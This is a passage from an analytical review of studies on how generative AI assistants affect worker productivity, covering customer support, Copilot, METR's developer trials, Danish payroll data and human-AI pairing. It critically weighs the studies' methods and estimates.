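The researchers also split workers into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial. They estimate that access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the bottom fifth and lowered them by 0.28 in the top fifth, where repeat contacts also rose by 0.9 percentage points. Top workers used the assistant in 18% of chats and bottom workers in 39%, so blind trust in it is an unlikely cause. The researchers suggest that the assistant disrupted how top workers handled several chats at once. When top workers used it, they spent more time away from each customer to open or diagnose other chats, and took longer to reply in the later stages of a chat. More of their customers also came back within ten minutes.

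These swings may be overstated, because some of the bottom fifth would probably have recovered without help. Among bottom-fifth workers who had the assistant, average ratings rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98. The researchers credit the assistant with a gain of 0.81, which leaves hardly any room for natural recovery. The same drift towards the average would make the tool look harmful to the top fifth. A real loss among the best workers is still plausible, given the delays and the similar finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, but it may be smaller than estimated.

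### Less time in email, the same meetings

Microsoft's Copilot experiment covered many occupations. Dillon and colleagues have revised their paper on it more than once, and the most quoted figure, the hours each user saved on email, changed each time.

| Version | Workers | Who counts as a user | Weekly saving per user | Weekly saving per person offered Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 6,000 | Workers who used the tool | 3 hours | 1.4 hours |
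| May 2025 | 7,137 | Workers who used it in at least half of the weeks | 3.6 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Latest | 7,137 | The 80% who used it, in the second half of the trial | 2 hours | 1.4 hours |

The 1.4 hours in the last row, a cut of about 12%, comes from Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, a summary of the revised paper. The effect of the offer barely changed between versions, but the saving per user depends on how strictly each version defines a user. The two-hour figure better reflects what an ordinary user saved.

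Even the two-hour saving depends on what counts as time on email. In Dillon and colleagues' data, a spell of email ends only when the worker opens no messages for 15 minutes, so someone who glances at a new message every ten minutes while preparing a budget is counted as being on email all morning. By this measure, workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email before the trial. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, found that they spent three hours a week reading emails and that access to Copilot cut this by 12 minutes. Much of the two-hour saving may therefore come from checking email in fewer sittings, which frees time for concentration but does not remove two hours of work. In the May 2025 version, regular users gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email, while replying to about as many email threads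 as before.

Copilot changed little else. Workers used it most in Teams, Microsoft's video meeting program, where it can summarise what people said, but they spent as long in meetings as before and didn't finish more documents. The clearest change was in documents edited by several people. These took 12 days on average, and regular users finished them about three days sooner.

Dillon and colleagues offer two explanations for why time spent in meetings stayed the same. The first is that workers may have used the time they saved for more of the same activity, such as brainstorming in meetings. If so, the kinds of meetings they attended should have changed, but they hardly did. The second is that people can reorganise their own inbox without asking anyone, but a shorter meeting needs everybody's agreement. A firm could buy at most 300 licences at the time, and the typical participant had one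 close colleague with Copilot. Workers with more such colleagues did not change their meetings significantly more than the rest. This is a weak test of the second explanation, because even in the half of workers whose close colleagues had the most access, only 37% of those colleagues had it on average.

Copilot use also varied widely between firms. Workers with a licence opened it in 6% of weeks on average at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm explained 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for their earlier work habits and under 5% for industry. Dillon and colleagues could not determine why firms differed, but training and management are obvious possible explanations. All the firms had volunteered for the trial, so the gap might be wider among companies in general.

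### One person with AI and two without

Copilot was given to individuals without changing their teams, whereas *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) varied team structure as well as access to AI. Researchers randomly assigned professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work on real product innovation challenges either alone or with a colleague, and either with or without AI. The working paper covers 776 people and the version in *Organization Science* covers 791.

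People who worked alone with AI performed as well as pairs without it, which is a large saving in staff time for any task that a company now gives to two people. The working paper also reports that, without AI, research staff leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards commercial ones, while people with AI proposed a more balanced mix whatever their background. Some of what a colleague from another department contributes is general knowledge of that department's concerns, much of which a language model also has.

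The result does not mean that an assistant can replace a colleague in general. Teammates were assigned at random, so they did not have years of shared experience. Teams that did might have beaten one person with AI. A colleague can also remember why last year's product failed, persuade a sceptical manager and help when the plan goes wrong, and comparing answers to a set challenge captures little of this. A company saves nothing unless it decides to give such projects to one person. The same need for a company decision kept Copilot users' meetings at their old length.

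### What trials in companies add and miss

Gains look smaller in companies than in laboratories, partly because workers don't always use the tools. The typical worker with a Copilot licence opened it in 39% of weeks. Noy and Zhang's participants wrote 40% faster, but in Dillon and colleagues' study, workers who received Copilot finished their documents only about 3% sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Noy and Zhang timed people while they wrote, whereas Dillon and colleagues counted the days from a document's creation to its completion. That period includes nights and time spent waiting for colleagues, so an assistant can halve the writing time and leave the delivery date almost unchanged.

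Companies also record effects that a half-hour exercise cannot produce. When support workers had the assistant, their customers wrote more politely, and the share of customers who asked for a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6%. New workers' chance of quitting fell by about 10 percentage points, from 25%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are less confident in this last result because the company may have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

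Quality is easiest to judge in customer support, where a company can check whether a customer comes back with the same problem. Most knowledge work has no such signal. Microsoft's logs record when a worker finished a document, but not whether it was good or whether a colleague had to correct it later. If Copilot users sent vaguer emails that took their readers more time to deal with, the trial would have counted only the time the senders saved.

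These trials were too short to capture how pay and jobs respond. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the software company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours, but they had no data on hiring or wages. Managers told them that support workers may have earned larger bonuses with the tool, and that companies commonly raise the targets once too many people meet them. None of these companies tested the agents that now carry out whole tasks by themselves.

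Another long-term question is whether the company will keep getting good examples to train its assistant on. It uses the chats of its best workers, who increasingly send the assistant's own suggestions. If they stop inventing better answers, later versions will have less to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline during their study, as workers who received a more recent version gained as much in their first month as those who had started earlier. But most of the rollout took only a few months, and the problem they describe could take years to appear.

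## Experiments with software developers

Researchers have measured the effect of AI on programmers more often than on any other knowledge workers. Programming suits experiments because shared projects keep a dated record of every change and colleagues usually review code before accepting it. The results range from large productivity gains to a loss. Much of this variation comes from differences in how researchers counted the work and who agreed to take part.

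### Completed tasks at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combine experiments at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large, unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave a random subset of its developers GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, before the rest could have it. This is a different product from the office assistant in Dillon and colleagues' trial. The companies designed and ran the experiments, according to the business school MIT Sloan, and the researchers, two of whom work at Microsoft, analysed the data.

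Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. That range is wide for a sample of 4,867 people, probably because output varies so much between developers. The results also differed between the companies. Less experienced developers gained more, as in customer support, and Cui and colleagues found that they were also more likely to adopt Copilot. Since the 26% applies only to people who used it, a company that gives everyone a licence should expect a smaller average gain.

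The tool was also an early one. Microsoft's rollout began in 2022 and the other two in 2023, according to the US Congressional Research Service's summary, *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*.

A more basic problem is that the outcome, the number of pull requests, can change even when the amount of work does not. A developer can submit the same work as one large pull request or three small ones, and an assistant may encourage smaller ones. Counting finished tasks is better than counting lines of code, but it still has this problem.

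### METR's trial with a fixed list of tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the METR trial in which AI slowed developers down. The researchers fixed the list of tasks before anyone knew which ones would allow AI. The 16 participants worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. They had contributed to their own project for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

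Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, split into tasks of about two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers could use any AI tool, or none, on 136 tasks and had to work without AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on fixes that a reviewer asked for.

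On a simple comparison of averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer. But the coin flips had by chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log(actual time) = α + β × (1 if AI allowed, otherwise 0) + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

Here β measures the difference in log time between tasks done with and without AI that the developers had expected to take equally long. The estimate is roughly 0.17, so tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers' self-reported times seem reliable, because in the subset with usable recordings the slowdown was 24% by self-report and 25% by recording length.

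| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from a 2% to a 39% increase in time taken. The lower end is close to zero, so the trial gives only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down. It gives much stronger evidence against the expected speed-ups of 20% to 39%, which lie far outside the interval.

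### Where the time went

AI was optional, so developers who noticed that it was wasting their time could have stopped using it, and the effect should have been zero at worst. Becker and colleagues therefore count over-optimism as one cause of the slowdown. The developers kept using AI because they believed it was helping.

In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting about 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, so they often spent time checking code they then threw away. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and wrote the solution by hand. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said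 they often had to make major changes to it.

AI had little to add because the developers already knew their projects well. The slowdown was larger on tasks similar to those they had often done before, and on tasks they could do from memory. Several found AI useful on unfamiliar tasks. One who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes) estimated that a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI. The best customer-support workers also gained nothing, presumably because they already knew most of what the assistant could suggest.

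The projects were also hard for AI. They had more than a million lines of code on average and were about ten years old, and much of what the maintainers knew about them was not written down. A maintainer may know that an odd-looking line keeps the program working with old data. Such projects also have strict requirements for documentation, tests and style. In preliminary tests, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right but did not meet these requirements. Newer models still had this problem. In March 2026 METR reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' solutions that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark.

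None of these explanations is firmly established. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes, found support for five and evidence against six, and could not settle the other ten. With only 16 developers, splitting the data by task or by person leaves very small groups. The researchers could largely rule out several faults in the experiment. Developers used AI on only three of 54 recorded tasks where it was forbidden, the slowdown was no smaller among developers who used similar editors whether or not AI was allowed, and most used the best models then available.

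Skill with the tools is one possible cause that remains unsettled. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to work about 25% faster with AI, which could suggest that the others had not yet learned to use it. After publication, a second developer told METR that their reported experience was wrong and that they had over 100 hours. AI had slowed that developer down, and including their tasks brings the speed-up for developers with more than 50 hours to roughly zero.

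AI may also have led developers to do more than the task required. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the forecast length of the task, though this difference could be due to chance. If they did more, the slowdown would overstate the loss in productivity. But developers who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others.

One participant, writing in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, was struck by how much more capable the models had become since the trial began in February 2025.

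### When developers won't work without AI

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial that METR started in August 2025 to follow these changes. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. With AI, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time, and new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The intervals for both groups include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

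The smaller gain among the new developers doesn't quite fit the explanations from the first trial, because their projects included smaller and newer ones, where AI should have helped more. But the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance, and the new developers may also have held back more of the tasks best suited to AI.

METR calls its own data unreliable, mainly because participants held back some tasks and more developers than before declined to join the trial. Leaving out even one task can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial to avoid the risk of doing it by hand, the trial will measure no gain.

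Random assignment doesn't help here because it happens only after the developer submits a task. The comparison is still fair for the tasks in the trial, but those are no longer the tasks that matter most.

Other problems probably push the estimate in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest ones, working by hand would look faster than it is. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another and could not say how much time each had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have led some people to decline to take part for reasons unrelated to AI.

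METR concludes that the estimate is probably a lower bound and that AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier. It also notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error. The size of the true gain remains uncertain because the developers most likely to show a large gain are the least willing to be in the control group.

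### Comparing two models instead

One way around the refusals is to give everyone AI and compare different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants were randomly assigned Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both made by Anthropic, and had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

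Because everyone does the same task, participants can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best. But the experiment compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so it doesn't measure how much AI adds to unaided work. Fable 5 would make people about 3.6 times as fast as working by hand if Opus 4.6 had already doubled their speed on this task, but 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 had saved them no time.

The pilot also covers a single task with an unusually clear score. An agent can run the script, time it and try again, but it cannot test a design decision or an argument in a paper this way. The 1.8 figure compares the time needed to reach one level of performance, so it does not measure how much better the Fable 5 users' scripts were at the end of the eight hours.

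### Pooling the studies

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 estimates from 14 studies of programmers' productivity, published between 2022 and 2025. The average effect was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58, measured as Hedges' g, which is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

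The average effect varied by setting, from 0.73 in laboratory experiments to 0.19 in company studies and 0.01 in studies of open-source projects. Only the laboratory figure differed reliably from zero.

Laboratory tasks are short and need little knowledge of an existing project. In an experiment by Peng and co-authors, developers wrote a basic web server in JavaScript and finished 56% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues point out that models train on a lot of similar code. The low figure for companies is consistent with the 26% gain that Cui and colleagues measured, because a sizeable percentage gain can be a small fraction of a standard deviation when developers differ widely in output.

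Almost all the variation in the pooled results reflects real differences between studies. Maier and colleagues put the standard deviation of the true effects at about 0.47. If those effects are normally distributed around 0.33, AI would reduce productivity in roughly a quarter of settings, so a slowdown like METR's is unusual but not extraordinary. The quality of the evidence may matter too, since studies with a lower risk of bias averaged 0.08 and those with a higher risk averaged 0.50, although this difference could be due to chance.

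Maier and colleagues also found that the average did not rise as newer studies came in, and they suggest that stronger models may not be the main source of gains. Their method tests this poorly because they added studies one at a time to a running average, so even a clear improvement in the latest studies would have only a small effect on the average. The analysis also covers studies only up to 2025, before most research on agents appeared.

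### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers in METR's first trial had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged how AI affected those times, which is harder to learn from experience because developers don't usually do the same task both with and without AI.

Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and they may also have mistaken feeling less tired for finishing sooner. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which could be a reasonable choice for developers who prefer easier work even when it takes longer.

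Self-reports now point to much larger gains, and it is hard to say how much to discount them. Looking back in METR's spring 2026 survey, the median respondent put the gain in the value of their work at 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's trial was recording a slowdown. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because they come from different people and value is not the same as time.

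METR also looked more closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, though perhaps too much.

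Subtracting 40 percentage points from today's survey answers would not reliably correct them. METR knows of only one study with both survey answers and experimental results for the same people and the same measure, its own trial with 16 developers. The developers' 40-point error dates from a time when the tools were impressive but still needed a lot of correction, so it could be smaller or larger now.

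A person can test whether an assistant saves them time by copying METR's method on a small scale. They list tasks in advance, flip a coin to decide whether to use the assistant on each one, and time every task, including corrections. A few dozen tasks will reveal only a large effect. Even with 246 tasks, METR could only narrow the slowdown to between 2% and 39%.

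## Surveys, usage logs and payroll records

An AI assistant speeds up only some office tasks. Suppose someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week on writing, and AI cuts that time by 40%, about the saving that Noy and Zhang measured. That person saves 1.6 hours, or 4% of the week. Checking the output and using the assistant irregularly reduce this saving.

| | Hours saved per week | Share of the week |
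|---|---|---|
| 40% off four hours of writing | 1.6 | 4% |
| After half an hour of checking | 1.1 | 2.8% |
| With use in only 39% of weeks | 0.4 | 1.1% |

The half-hour of checking is an assumption, and the 39% is how often the typical worker in Dillon and colleagues' experiment opened Copilot. With these figures, a 40% gain on one task becomes a gain of about 1% over the working week, too small to distinguish from zero in most surveys and payroll records. To save a fifth of the week at the same speed-up, workers would have to use an assistant every week on tasks that fill half their time, without needing to check its output.

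The table is also based on the assumption that people use the time they save. This is hard to observe in a short experiment, so researchers have looked for it in records of pay, software use and finished products.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked Danish workers' survey answers to payroll records. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations where chatbots are likely to save time, including software developers, journalists, teachers and accountants, and received about 25,000 complete responses. The average time saving was 3%, a little over an hour in Denmark's standard 37-hour week. If chatbots cut the time for each task they were used on by 40%, this would mean they helped with less than a tenth of the week's work.

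Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged AI use and 4% if it did not, but the gaps were just as large before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how the two groups' earnings and hours had changed since the release, and found no difference. The 2025 version of their paper rules out effects larger than 1%. The 2026 revision, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, covers the same two years after the release and rules out effects larger than 2%.

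The researchers would probably have detected a pay rise if employers had passed the whole 3% on to workers, but they could have missed a rise of half that size. The results are more informative for people who reported saving more than an hour a day, at least 13% of their working time. They did not get larger pay rises than non-users either. Either they overestimate the time they save, as the developers in METR's first trial did, or their employers do not pay them for the extra work. Humlum and Vestergaard could not test which explanation is right, because their data from company accounts ended in 2022. Their study provides strong evidence about pay and hours, but little about how much people produced.

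Comparing users with non-users would also miss any effect that reached both groups equally. Humlum and Vestergaard think such an effect is small, partly because 99.5% of non-users said AI had not affected their earnings. Danish workers in the 11 exposed occupations also kept a stable share of the country's total earnings, at about 20%. In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) found that US earnings rose after ChatGPT's release in occupations highly exposed to language models. They compared occupations by how much of the work AI could help with, so they could not tell whether the people who used it were the ones who earned more.

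### Where the saved time went

In the Danish survey, 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Suh and Oh concluded the opposite about Korean workers, because the time they saved had almost no relation to their output. People may be reluctant to tell a government statistics office that they are resting at work. Both findings could also be right if the other tasks add little to output.

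Some of those tasks exist only because of AI. About 17% of users had taken on new tasks where the employer promoted chatbots, and about 8% had done so where it did not. Reviewing AI output for quality, ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks, and fitting chatbots into the organisation's work, for example by writing rules for their use, made up about 26%. AI also created work for people who had saved no time with it. Of the teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

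Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, though too few users switched to change the average. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots give newcomers expertise they would otherwise lack, but people who have just started an unfamiliar job also have more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

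The payroll records can also be used to test whether AI is replacing junior staff. Early-career employment fell in several of the exposed occupations in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that AI adoption could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of the decline in the early-career share of employment, which was about 0.6 points. This analysis would not detect firms that stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

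### What usage logs count

Logs don't depend on people's memory, but they record activity, which is easier to increase than output. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) analysed logs from Microsoft's office programs at several large international companies. People who used AI more than 100 times in the 20 weeks after adopting it increased their actions in programs for producing content, such as Word, by 21.2%. Their actions in communication programs rose by 7.1%, although they read and organised less email. One hundred uses in 20 weeks is about one per working day, a fairly low threshold for heavy use.

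These increases are relative to people who had not adopted AI, but Counts defined heavy users by what they did after adoption. A busy period could therefore raise both their AI use and their activity in Word, just as it can distort comparisons of developers. The same problem affects Counts's finding that activity kept rising with AI use among people who used it 100 to 500 times.

Even a real increase in actions may not mean more finished work. A person who generates a long draft, deletes half of it and rewrites the rest can perform more actions than one who writes a short memo by hand. In the randomised experiment, access to Copilot did not significantly increase the number of documents people finished. Counts's figures are better evidence that people changed how they work, spending more time on documents relative to messages, than that they finished a fifth more work.

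Companies often use an even simpler measure, the number of people who use the tool. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) explains that Microsoft's Copilot dashboard counts someone as an active user after a single intentional action in 28 days. The paper also cites ActivTrak, a seller of work-monitoring software, which found that 82% of AI users kept using AI from one quarter to the next, but only 2% reached the stage of using it consistently in their work. A dashboard can therefore show that nearly everyone has adopted AI when very few people's jobs have changed.

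### A quota of 200 queries a month

Some employers require a minimum amount of AI use. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a large Chinese medical-device company that opened an AI assistant to about 5,000 employees in March 2025. The assistant could search the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60, but only 14.8% of staff tried it in the first month.

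The company then required 200 queries a month from everyone outside production. Staff who repeatedly missed the target paid a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once. Usage rose sharply after the quota began, but Gong and colleagues could not determine how much of the rise it caused because every branch started at the same time.

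The researchers had the full text of every query, so they could see how people reached the target. They classed 31% of queries as exact repeats of something the same person had asked that month, or as personal or off-task. Among people who used the assistant, 12% stopped at exactly 200 queries and only 5% went above 220. Each of the last working days of the month accounted for 7–8% of that month's queries, compared with about 3% for a day in the first half. The true share of padding was probably higher than 31%, because a repeated question with one word changed did not count as a repeat.

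In July, after complaints that the quota took too much time, headquarters lowered it from 200 to 100. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as binding while others waited for confirmation. Nineteen branches switched at once, others switched over the following months, and 15 were still enforcing the old quota in December. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare similar branches with different quotas.

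Lowering the target cut use by about 29 queries per person per month, or 30%. Of those, 26 were repeated or off-task. Useful queries fell by fewer than three, a drop that could be due to chance. A manager looking only at the number of queries would have thought adoption was collapsing.

Monthly sales rose by 7% among the sales staff, the only employees whose individual results the company recorded. This result compares a high quota with a lower one, so it does not show that AI raises sales or that people sell more without it. The increase is surprisingly large, because the lower quota freed only about an hour a month, well under 1% of working time, if each of the 29 dropped queries took two minutes. The timing of that hour may matter, as staff had been rushing to fill the quota in the last days of the month, when they may also have had sales to close. The estimate is uncertain, with a margin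 of error from about 1% to 13% and data from only eight branches, although it stayed about the same when Gong and colleagues left out any one branch.

### Code written and software released

Saved time can also disappear because a later step takes as long as before. Demirer and colleagues' study found a 2.8-fold rise in commits but a 1.3-fold rise in releases. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a 50% rise in projects, which falls between the two.

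A simple model shows how these numbers fit together. Suppose that work on a release has two parts, writing code and everything else, such as review and testing, and that one follows the other. Suppose also that the rise in commits means that coding became 2.8 times as fast. If coding originally took a share s of the time, then the time per release changes to

(1 − s) + s/2.8 = 1/1.3

This gives s ≈ 0.36, so coding would have taken a little over a third of the time. Even if AI cut coding time to zero, releases would rise by only about 56%, because the other 64% of the work would remain. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

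The model is crude, since teams review one piece of code while they write the next, and developers write a lot of code they never mean to release. But the limit applies to any work in which people must approve or combine what AI produces. Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to speed up the later steps too, which would raise the limit. Even then, demand might not keep up, since usage of new apps did not grow with their number.

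### Satisfied users without a clear gain

Organisations testing an AI assistant often ask staff how many minutes it saved them, and the answers can be favourable even when the organisation gains little. A UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot found no clear rise in productivity, according to the Greek news report *Microsoft 365 Copilot δεν υπάρχει σαφή αύξηση της παραγωγικότητας* (iGuRu.gr, 2025). Users were satisfied with its help in summarising meetings and drafting emails. Copilot sped up some routine tasks but slowed down more complex ones, such as analysis.

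Both results can be true of the same person. Someone who saves ten minutes on each of two meeting summaries and loses twenty on a faulty analysis has saved no time that day. If a survey asks how much time Copilot saved, the person may think first of the summaries and blame the lost twenty minutes on the spreadsheet. Such errors in estimating time saved can be large, as METR's first trial showed. A trial that records only reported minutes would therefore tend to find a gain that might disappear if it also timed the work and graded the result.

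### Work that colleagues have to repair

The drawbacks so far have mostly affected the person using the assistant. In September 2025, researchers at BetterUp, a leadership coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab described one that affects other people. They called it "workslop", meaning AI-made reports, emails or slides that look finished but contain too little substance to be useful. The sender saves time, but the recipient has to work out what is missing and redo the work.

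In the survey reported in BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, 40% of American desk workers believed they had received workslop in the past month. On average, respondents put it at 15.4% of the work they received. Managers were more likely to receive it than other staff, at 54% compared with 38.5%. BetterUp estimates that each case takes about two hours to deal with, and that workslop costs $186 per employee per month and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

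At $186 a month, the annual cost for 10,000 people would be about $22 million, so the $9 million total works only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop. The average over all employees is then about $75 a month. The other two figures are hard to reconcile with the $186. If 15.4% of all work received took two hours to repair, each piece would take its recipient 18 minutes on average. Someone who received ten pieces a day would spend three hours a day on repairs, which would cost more than $186 a month. Respondents may have had only large documents in mind, or they may have overestimated how often the problem occurs.

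The survey also relied on recipients to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and people may be quick to blame it for anything long and vague. It made no comparison with earlier years, although colleagues wrote padded reports long before ChatGPT. BetterUp has an interest in the result too, since its summary of the research ends by offering its platform as the solution. Fortune (2025) discusses workslop alongside a rival explanation for companies' weak returns from AI, a "learning gap" in which people and organisations do not yet know how to use the tools properly.

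The mechanism is plausible, because Noy and Zhang's participants edited ChatGPT's text little and the BCG consultants' wrong answers were well written. The survey is reasonable evidence that many employees recognise the problem, but weak evidence of how much it costs.

Nobody has measured how much of the time AI saves senders is lost by colleagues who receive workslop, but workslop could cancel most of the saving even if it is uncommon. If AI saves the writer of each report 20 minutes, and one report in six takes up two extra hours of a colleague's time, the organisation saves no time overall. Usage logs and surveys of senders would still record the 20 minutes as a gain.

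### What firms report

Generative AI is widely used, but its measured effects on whole firms are small. In the Danish survey, about 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use and only 6% banned it. Total working hours at workplaces that encouraged it did not change relative to others, and Humlum and Vestergaard rule out a difference of more than 2%. They cite a 2026 study by Yotzov and co-authors, which found that firms had widely adopted generative AI but saw limited effects on employment or revenue productivity. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026) describes the same gap between the real gains in controlled studies and the few that had appeared in national statistics by February 2026.

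Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't could exaggerate its effect, because more productive firms adopt it sooner. In Denmark, a firm twice as productive as another was 4.7 percentage points more likely to encourage chatbot use. The bias should be modest there, since firms' size, age and other recorded characteristics explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation.

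Economists have two main explanations for the small effects. One is that the gains are real but cover too little of the working week to show up in a firm's accounts. The other is that the gains take time to appear. When a firm adopts a new general-purpose technology, its staff spend time on training, new rules and reorganisation, which the accounts record as labour but not as output. Measured productivity can therefore stall or fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Humlum and Vestergaard favour this second explanation and cite the new tasks in their survey as the kind of investment it predicts.

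Today's small effects fit both explanations, so only later data can distinguish between them. If firms are investing, workplaces that trained their staff and changed their routines early should pull ahead. The Danish workplaces that combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training had not done so by December 2024, when the records ended. In these workplaces, 28% of workers used a chatbot daily and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Two years may be too short for a reorganisation to show results, and the records end before companies began to use agents widely.

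## When adding a person improves the result

Most studies so far have compared people who had an AI assistant with people who did not. A firm can use that comparison to judge whether the assistant is worth buying, but not whether its users still add anything. That requires also scoring what the AI produces by itself. Noy and Zhang did this for some of their writing tasks, and raw ChatGPT text earned the same grades as text that people had worked on. In other kinds of work people add much more, and in some they make the result worse.

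### Pairs compared with the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers, selected from 5,126 published between January 2020 and June 2023, and gave 370 effect sizes. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

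Vaccaro and colleagues measure the gap between the pair and the better partner in standard deviations, as Hedges' g, the unit that Maier and colleagues used for programmers. A negative value means that the pair did worse. The average g was −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the pairs would score 2.3 points below the better partner on average. This loss is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

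Human-AI pairs did much better than people working alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people without it. A firm that ran only this comparison would call the tool a success without learning whether the AI would have done better alone. The 0.64 may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies were more likely to be published if AI had helped people. They found no such signs for the comparison between the pairs and the better of the person or the AI working alone.

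The better partner is a hard baseline to beat, though, because Vaccaro and colleagues could identify it after seeing the results, while a manager has to choose in advance. A manager who does not know whether the AI or the employee is better at a task may reasonably use both and accept a slightly worse result than the better one alone would have given. Choosing the partner with the higher measured average also tends to favour whichever one scored higher by chance in that experiment, which makes pairs look slightly worse than they are, especially in small studies.

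Almost all of the variation in the results (98%) reflects real differences between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular pair. One difference was the type of task. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decisions, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and there the average effect of pairing was negative (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, it was positive (g = 0.19). The confidence interval for that gain includes zero, but the difference between decisions and creation is statistically significant.

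Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide between a person and an AI. A person can supply the idea for a picture while the AI fills in the routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and the person then usually made the final choice.

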